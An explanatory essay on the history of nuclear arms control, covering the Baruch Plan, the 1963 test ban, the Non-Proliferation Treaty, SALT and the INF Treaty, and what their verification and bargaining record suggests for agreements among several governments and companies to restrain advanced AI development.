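# Two-party and many-party nuclear arms control as a precedent for AI restraint

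## Nuclear-armed states, arms control and the comparison with AI

In nuclear arms control, states that may remain rivals agree to limit nuclear weapons or their use. For most of its history, nearly all of it has been between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, the two countries' leaders spent five decades limiting and reducing their warheads, missiles and bombers through a series of two-party agreements. From the 1980s, those agreements also let each side send inspectors onto the other's territory. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

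No treaty has put comparable limits on China or the six other nuclear-armed states. When Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised only to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the three leaders set out no steps toward limiting their arsenals.

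### The nine arsenals

The most widely used count of nuclear weapons comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the world total in January 2026 at about 12,187 warheads. Roughly 2,440 of those were retired and waiting to be dismantled, nearly all of them American or Russian. The table excludes retired warheads and shows each state's military stockpile (warheads available for use) and how many of those warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

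| State | First nuclear test | Military stockpile | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 120 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 280 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 34 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 0 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 0 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 | 0 |
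| Total | | 9,745 | 4,012 |

Two of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and Russia, hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. The other seven together hold 1,645, less than half of the American stockpile. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile.

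These figures are less certain than they look. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think the number is probably closer to 4,400. The 200-warhead gap is larger than India's arsenal. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on private remarks by American officials. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally at the Federation of American Scientists, lists no deployed Indian warheads, while the SIPRI table lists 12, although much the same people produce both.

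Official data are also getting scarcer. Britain stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. New START had required the United States and Russia to declare their deployed forces to each other, which helped outside analysts check their estimates, but that requirement ended when the treaty expired. Negotiators writing limits for several states today would start with less shared information than American and Russian negotiators had in 2010, although governments could still give treaty partners unpublished figures in confidence.

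### What arms control is for

The standard account of the purpose of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post by the analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, quotes their definition at length and calls it the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin start from the premise that military relations between enemies are never pure conflict. Both sides have an interest in avoiding "a war that neither side wants", limiting the violence if war comes, and spending less on the competition. Agreements can serve any of these interests even if the two sides remain enemies.

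Schelling made the same argument in game-theoretic terms in *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper published the same year. He called military preparation a "nonzero-sum" activity because one side's loss is not automatically the other's gain, so some changes leave both better off. He added that arms control would not necessarily reduce the level of armament. Disarmament, by contrast, aims at fewer weapons or none. For example, two rivals might each replace vulnerable land-based missiles with submarines that the other cannot find. Neither would have fewer weapons, but war would be less likely because neither would need to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its missiles on the ground.

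Governments have often wanted different things from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a paper in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (where it places Schelling and Halperin) and advantage. A government pursuing advantage wants terms that bind its rival more tightly than itself. Between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain held Japan's naval strength to 60% of each of theirs. The paper argues that successful agreements have tended to serve several aims at once, and its main case is the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If so, states can sign a limit without agreeing on why they want it. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to bring in more parties, but it also makes signing weak evidence that a state intends to cooperate.

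Much of this thinking assumed two sides. Schelling and Halperin wrote of what "neither side wants", and Henry Kissinger, in a competing definition that Krepon reprints, required that "both sides" build forces able to survive an attack. Robert Bowie's definition did cover "any agreement among several powers", but Krepon describes it as one of those that fell out of use. Assuming two sides was a reasonable simplification in 1961, when two arsenals dwarfed all others. As a result, though, the founding theory gives little direct guidance on a multipolar contest (one with three or more major players).

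### Five terms

Washington and Moscow bargained on the basis of parity, or rough equality between their arsenals. Under New START, each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads, the long-range kind that can reach the other's homeland, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The preamble to an earlier treaty, SALT II, which the National Academies reproduce, describes the two governments as acting on "the principle of equality and equal security". Equal ceilings were attractive because they settled the question of who gets more. They settle it much less easily between a state with 3,700 warheads and one with 620, because a common ceiling would require the first to make very deep cuts or encourage the second to build up.

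Verification is the process by which one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. The US Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes it as a sequence of steps. The treaty text defines compliance, monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort and compare the data. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence shows a violation and, if so, how to respond. The report concludes that verification is "almost always a matter of judgment". For example, if a satellite photographs an unfamiliar missile at a Russian base, analysts can say what it probably is, but political leaders in Washington have to decide whether it breaks the treaty and whether that matters.

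National technical means are the satellites, radars and other sensors a state uses to watch a rival without entering its territory. In the 1972 SALT I agreement (NTI, *salt 1*), each party agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means. New START made these systems more useful by helping the United States know where to look. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. States would run these sensors even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence.

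On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a declared or suspected site, and it requires consent. Under New START, an American team could arrive at a Russian missile base at short notice, pick one missile, and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each carry a single warhead back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover the vehicles as long as the number stayed visible. This addressed the transparency–security trade-off, a problem in every kind of inspection. Access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places holding only non-deployed ones.

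Breakout means leaving or breaking a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. The United States and Russia, for example, could now each deploy hundreds more warheads from storage within weeks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that New START's negotiators had this danger in mind when they capped launchers and bombers at 800, deployed or not, because stored warheads are of little use without something to launch them.

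The risk of breakout also determines how good verification has to be. American officials have called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. That test is harder to meet when arsenals are small. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3 per cent to a force of 1,550 and change very little, but they would equal more than a fifth of Britain's stockpile of 225. Verification that was good enough for two large arsenals might therefore be too loose for an agreement that included small ones or reduced all arsenals to low numbers.

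### The question for AI

People concerned with advanced AI are interested in this record because they see a similar mix of motives. An organisation training the most capable models may want everyone to slow down but fear doing so alone, because its rivals would pull ahead and the danger would remain. A government may feel the same about its national industry. This is close to the situation Schelling described, in which opponents have a common interest that neither can safely act on alone. American and Soviet leaders found a way to act on their common interest despite a bitter rivalry.

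An agreement can build on a preference for collective restraint only if that preference already exists, and not every company or government thinks that slowing down would be desirable even if all did it. The nuclear success was also between only two governments, whereas AI restraint, meaning an agreed limit, delay or condition on developing or deploying advanced AI, would need several governments and many companies to hold back together. It therefore matters what happened to nuclear restraint as the number of major players grew, and how much of that would carry over to AI.

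Verification, trust and bargaining are worth following from 1945 onward. Verification concerns what each state could learn about the others' weapons and how much secrecy it had to give up in return. Trust concerns whether governments expected their rivals to comply. Inspections could build trust as well as substitute for it. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of the US Congress who wanted to keep the inspections of the 1991 START treaty argued in 2007 that the openness these required had "bred confidence" on both sides. Bargaining concerns who took part in negotiations, whose weapons counted, and what ratio the parties would accept.

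The effect of the number of nuclear powers on arms control is hard to isolate, because that number rarely changed by itself. Political relations, the balance between arsenals and the weapons themselves were changing too, and any of these can prevent or end an agreement. It would be easy to blame the wrong cause for the recent breakdowns. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, on-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. By then, the United States had broken off strategic talks with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. In each case only two governments were involved, and the stated reason for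 the break was a political dispute or the pandemic. The number of parties at the table therefore cannot have been the obstacle, though rivalry among three powers may well have made the disputes worse.

Problems caused by technology can also be mistaken for problems caused by the number of nuclear powers. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and Kristensen and Korda report that no public evidence shows whether those missiles carry nuclear warheads. The United States would face the same uncertainty if China were its only rival. The effects of unequal arsenals are even harder to separate from the effects of having more nuclear powers, because every nuclear power after the first two has had a far smaller arsenal than theirs.

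The great achievement of the two-party era was the fall in the world's inventory of nuclear warheads, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to some 12,187, but it has more than one possible explanation. When New START lapsed, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, credited arms control with helping to remove thousands of weapons (Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General*). Kristensen and colleagues give the more recent agreements less credit, observing that the overwhelming part of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The first START treaty took effect in that decade, but the Cold War had also ended, and neither government saw the same need for so many warheads. The treaty probably helped, but the timing alone cannot show how much. The effect of adding parties is also hard to isolate, because no third state has ever joined the two with an arsenal to match theirs. Any estimate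 has to come from comparing cases that also differed in other ways.

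## 1945–1968: from one nuclear power to five

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but by the end of 1964 four more countries had tested a bomb. The most ambitious attempt to prevent this spread came at the start, when only one country had an arsenal to give up.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states. At its opening session on 14 June, the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity "potentially dangerous to world security" (full speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run all plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could operate research reactors and make radioactive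 tracers only under licence from the authority.

International ownership was meant to make verification easier. Most of the steps needed for peaceful nuclear power are also needed for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess how its owners intended to use the output. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, any plant in other hands would be a violation, whatever its owners intended. Baruch called this an "unambiguous danger signal". The idea came from a board of consultants, mostly scientists and engineers, whose work shaped the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946.

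Baruch added penalties for violations. He estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That left too little time for a long debate, so he wanted no country to be able to veto penalties in the UN Security Council. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the officials and consultants behind the earlier report unanimously opposed this addition. They saw international control as a way to warn other governments that a country had started building bombs, and would have left the response to those governments.

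The order of steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Under the American plan, the authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then take over other activities in later stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system, including penalties, was working, and Baruch gave no date for this. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, had argued that a single-step handover would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior, because the United States had sent most of its troops home and the Soviet Union had not. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm.

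Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a system of control would follow. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, as documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show.

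Molotov had a point, because the Acheson–Lilienthal report had reassured Americans that all the operating plants would be on US soil during the transition, so the United States would be ahead if the scheme collapsed. The Soviet Union would meanwhile have opened its uranium deposits to foreigners and given up its own bomb programme. Gromyko's sequence was no fairer. It asked the United States to take the first risk by disarming before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Wu reports that Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants and offered almost nothing on secret ones.

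A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" and find that the US administration had itself lost hope by mid-1946.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission failed because of a dispute between the United States, which had the bomb, and the Soviet Union, which did not. The number of countries involved had little to do with it. In December 1946, ten of the commission's 12 members approved its first report, which largely followed the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission declared an impasse in May 1948 and stopped work in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

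### Three inspections or seven

The next serious negotiation began in 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a narrower measure, a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the air or under water from a distance, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor.

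Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. By early 1963 he was offering three a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, and Khrushchev regarded anything above three as spying, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

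The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and about who should run a worldwide detection network. The Americans wanted a single administrator for the network, and the Soviets wanted a board of three. Technical arguments within the United States made compromise harder. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, and American opponents of a ban treated this as proof that cheating would go undetected. Supporters replied that digging such a cavity in secret would be very difficult, and both sides were partly right.

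On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer, telling Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes Harriman's cable home, which said there was "obviously no use arguing point", so he and his British colleague agreed to negotiate a ban that needed no inspectors. The three countries' foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. It outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified records.

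The negotiators avoided the transparency–security trade-off by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that raised it. This let them agree within weeks. The treaty cut radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. According to an earlier National Security Archive collection, it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. Governments did not agree on the text of a ban on all tests until 1996.

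### France and China stay out

More than 100 other states signed the 1963 treaty. France and China, whose weapons programmes it would have hindered most, did not. France had tested its first bomb only three years earlier, and China had not yet tested one.

Two days after the signing, the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, explained his government's objections to the treaty to his American counterpart. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), he said the nuclear powers could use it to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly", since they remained free to build weapons and test them underground. Molotov had made a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, but Wang's also applied to the Soviet Union. China proposed instead a conference of all the world's heads of government to prohibit nuclear weapons entirely.

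Kennedy tried to persuade France to join. *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* (Smith, 1963) records that the American ambassador in Paris complained about vague wording on a possible offer of nuclear information to the French. President Charles de Gaulle still refused.

Both holdouts worried the negotiators. In June 1963 Kennedy told the British prime minister that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. In *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*, Harriman reported asking Gromyko whether the withdrawal clause should mention an expectation that other countries would join. The final text let any party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

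No country left the treaty, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union could presumably tolerate this because the outsiders' arsenals were tiny next to theirs and because they could both go on testing underground. They might not have been so patient with an outsider close to their own strength. France and China eventually moved their tests underground without signing, so a treaty's list of members can understate how many countries follow its rule.

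### Stopping China's bomb

While Harriman was negotiating the test ban, he also had instructions to find out whether Moscow would help stop China from getting nuclear weapons. The fullest account, Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), draws on declassified American records. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a test-ban treaty was to halt or delay the Chinese programme. Harriman wrote to him the next day that the two superpowers together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

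The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, reported in April on options ranging from diplomatic pressure and propaganda to sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. They thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, because China might retaliate and could break any promise it made under duress. They wrote that Soviet cooperation could make the difference "between escalation and quick acquiescence".

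Soviet officials were not interested. In May, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested a private exchange on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO fleet carrying nuclear missiles, in which West Germany would share. Soviet diplomats maintained that their government feared West German access to nuclear weapons much more than a Chinese bomb. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the fleet as part of a deal, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

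On 15 July Kennedy cabled Harriman to ask whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev would not discuss it seriously. He refused to isolate China while France was rejecting the test ban, and he predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. According to a declassified American paper at the National Security Archive, he also said that exploding one device was a long way from producing weapons. A Chinese delegation had just walked out of bitter talks in Moscow, and Khrushchev may simply have felt unable to plot with Washington against another communist state, however much he disliked its leaders. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman guessed that the quarrel with China was Khrushchev's main reason for wanting a test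 ban.

American officials kept looking for ways to act without him. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, deep in northern China, without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) describes a record in which William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, raised the idea of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing that the two superpowers would pass off as a mistake.

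It is hard to judge how close any of this came to happening. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes Bundy's handwritten "I'm for this" on a memo about a pre-emptive strike. Burr and Richelson interpret the note more cautiously, since Bundy may only have been asking for more analysis.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best case against a strike. He argued in October 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance in Asia, because China would remain exposed to American attack and could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he added that American intelligence might not have found all the targets, that bombing would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and that China would then rebuild underground. He was right to distrust the intelligence, because satellites and spy planes had located buildings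 but had not reliably shown what went on inside them. Analysts had misidentified a plant at Baotou as a source of plutonium and expected a plutonium bomb, but the device that China exploded on 16 October 1964 used highly enriched uranium, which is made by a different process.

A month before China's test, President Johnson's senior advisers told him they opposed an unprovoked American attack but still saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). Bundy saw Dobrynin again at the end of September. The Soviet government remained unresponsive, and Johnson, who was facing an election, dropped the matter.

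The two leading powers both disliked a third country's nuclear programme, but they had not united against it, partly because neither would sacrifice an ally. Washington would not trade away its promises to West Germany, and Moscow would not turn openly on China. Such alliances are one way that adding players complicates a bargain between two, but ideology and poor intelligence also mattered in this case.

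### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. China's test made that forecast more plausible and gave Washington and Moscow a reason to settle their argument about Germany. The Johnson administration let the proposed NATO nuclear fleet lapse. By the end of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators had broadly agreed on wording that barred nuclear states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone but did not affect the American weapons already in Europe under American control.

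In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They had left the article on inspections blank because America's European allies already had their own inspectorate and did not want to be subject to another. Non-nuclear states won some changes, including a stronger right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. They wanted that promise to name specific steps, such as an end to all nuclear testing, but the superpowers refused. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

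The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty sets different terms for nuclear-weapon states and all other countries. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May keep theirs, but may not transfer them or help non-nuclear states build them | May not build or acquire any |
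| Inspection | None required | Inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Civilian technology | Must help to share it | Have a right to it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate "in good faith", with no ceiling and no deadline | Same pledge |

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a Vienna-based body that governments founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Under its standard agreement, adopted in the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors audit the accounts, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. They aim to detect promptly whether a state has diverted enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors do not count warheads or missiles. All five nuclear-weapon states have volunteered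 some civilian sites for inspection, but they choose which ones.

This was a much weaker system than Baruch's. Nations kept their own plants, and the agency had to judge from samples and paperwork whether a permitted activity was hiding a forbidden one, which was the task the 1946 consultants had wanted to avoid. Governments accepted the system because it required less of them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread. That explanation seems right, though incomplete. Neither superpower was disarming by 1968, so neither had to disarm before the other.

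China denounced the treaty as a superpower plot. France abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on it, and said it would behave as though it had joined. Both acceded 24 years later, China in March 1992 and France in August.

France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but this does not prove that latecomers will eventually accept limits agreed by two leading states. By then both had the arsenals they had set out to build, and the treaty allowed them to keep these and add to them. The end of the Cold War had also changed what each government wanted from the rest of the world. Neither ever joined the 1963 test ban, which would have restricted their testing while they were developing their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had missed its 1967 cut-off and could join only as non-nuclear states.

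Nine states have nuclear weapons in 2026, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees to countries such as West Germany and Japan and the expense of a weapons programme. The treaty provided no way to decide how many weapons the five nuclear powers should have, or in what ratio. On the day it opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting their missiles. Britain, France and China did not take part.

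## 1969–2010: how Washington and Moscow verified limits on each other

President Johnson announced arms talks with Moscow in July 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them, and they opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Over the next four decades, these talks and their successors produced the agreements in the table. The table leaves out START II (1993), which never took effect, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which had no inspection rules of its own. Both governments used satellites and other national technical means to monitor every agreement, so the fourth column lists only additional verification measures.

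| Agreement | What it limited | Ceiling | Added checks | Forum for disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile-defence launchers, interceptors and radars | 100 launchers at each of two sites, later only one site | None | Standing Consultative Commission |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | US: 1,054 silos, 710 tubes. USSR: 1,618 silos, 950 tubes | None | Standing Consultative Commission |
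| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 each, then 2,250 from 1981 | Agreed figures for each side's forces | Standing Consultative Commission |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Zero | Declarations, inspections, monitors outside one factory in each country | Special Verification Commission |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Declarations, 28 short-notice inspections a year, factory monitors | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |
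| New START, 2010 | Long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads actually on the missiles | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Declarations, 18 inspections a year | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

### What satellites could count

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) took a year and a half to settle on an agenda. The Russian diplomat Nazarkin (2021) recounts that in May 1971 the two governments agreed to aim for a permanent treaty on missile defences and, for the time being, only some restrictions on offensive weapons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed agreements on both in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

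Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each country agreed to stay exposed to the other's missiles. A government with a nationwide defence might think it could strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in return, and its rival would build more missiles to get through the defence. The treaty therefore allowed only two small defended areas in each country, at least 1,300 kilometres apart. It also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

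The ABM Treaty's most detailed rules concerned radars. Interceptors are fairly easy to make and hide, but a large radar takes years to build and is visible from orbit, so its construction would alert the other side early to a breakout from the treaty. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. There they could detect an attack but would be badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

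The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive launchers for five years. It limited silos and submarines rather than missiles because these were easier to see from satellites. A silo takes months to dig and never moves. A missile submarine comes out of a known shipyard, and analysts can count its launch-tube hatches in a photograph. Missiles, however, can be hidden under lids or in sheds.

The United States had proposed a broader freeze in 1964, covering missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials privately concluded that they did not want foreign inspectors near their own warheads either, because a visit might reveal how the warheads worked. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that satellites solved this problem. By 1972 each side could see enough of the other's launchers from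 space that the United States dropped its demand for inspections.

Satellites were probably only part of the reason. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers of weapons, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, and by 1972 it had caught up. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of satellites from that of the Soviet buildup, although satellites better explain why the limits applied to launchers.

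The two countries' ceilings were unequal. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the United States 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes at the start, against 1,618 and 740 for the Soviet Union. Either side could add tubes up to its limit if it scrapped older missiles. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* explains why Washington accepted the lower ceiling. The agreement left out bombers and American aircraft based near Soviet territory, and the United States had more warheads and had already begun fitting missiles with several that could each hit a different target. The agreement did not restrict this, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the 1970s without building more silos.

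Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons, though it could continue its existing construction practices. Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates met in private. According to an official American commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, whenever the United States raised a question there, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the matter. That is a good record for a body that could not issue rulings, but the account comes from one of the two parties and overstates how well the commission handled a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

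SALT II tried to deal with missiles that carried several warheads. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, but each side could use ships and radars to track test flights and count the objects a missile released. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type would count as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever was inside. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, allowed each side up to 1,200 missile launchers of this kind, of which no more than 820 could be for land-based missiles.

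The treaty also stopped either side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type. The limit was ten for the Soviet RS-20 and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had never deployed more than three on a Minuteman III and promised not to. Bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles had to look different from those that did not, and the visible difference had to be related to the bomber's function, so different paint was not enough.

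SALT II was also the first of these agreements to include figures that both governments had signed. They listed 2,283 American launchers and bombers and 2,504 Soviet ones. In SALT I, the negotiators had worked largely from American estimates for both sides. The Soviet Union would not count its Backfire, a medium-range bomber that American officials worried could reach the United States. Brezhnev instead gave President Carter a written statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), limiting Backfire production to 30 a year.

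Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the treaty never took effect. Both states honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. That slightly overstates Soviet compliance, since the Soviet Union never cut the roughly 250 launchers needed to meet the treaty's lower ceiling. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

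### Inspectors at the factory gate

The next negotiation concerned missiles that satellites could not reliably count. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that was launched from a large truck and could reach Western Europe. Crews could move it at night and hide it. The United States planned to respond by deploying 572 missiles in Europe, but offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older equivalents.

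Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) ran from 1981 until Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving. The two sides disagreed about inspection as well as numbers. The United States had proposed visits to any missile-related site at any time, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. As a treaty became more likely after 1985, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. Coe and Vaynman report that critics called the original plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

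The hardest case was a plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 there and planned to keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. Inspectors could have told the missiles apart by opening each canister, but that would have revealed a great deal about the SS-25.

The missiles' second stages differed in size, so American engineers found a narrower test. A machine at the factory gate could X-ray just enough of each canister to measure the second stage. American monitors would know whether an SS-20 was leaving but learn little else. Soviet officials still worried about the device, and later accused the Americans of recording images several centimetres larger than agreed.

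Opinion in Moscow was also changing. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how disorganised the divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the army was mostly hiding its own failings, and Mikhail Gorbachev may have welcomed a way to discover them. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the United States was asking only to post them at the gates.

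Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Inspectors came in 1987 and not earlier because mobile missiles had made them necessary, a new machine had made them less dangerous, and the Soviet leadership had changed its mind. All three happened within a few years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A total ban also made the inspectors' work easier than a ceiling would have, because a single SS-20 left after the elimination period would be a violation and they did not have to count how many remained in the forests.

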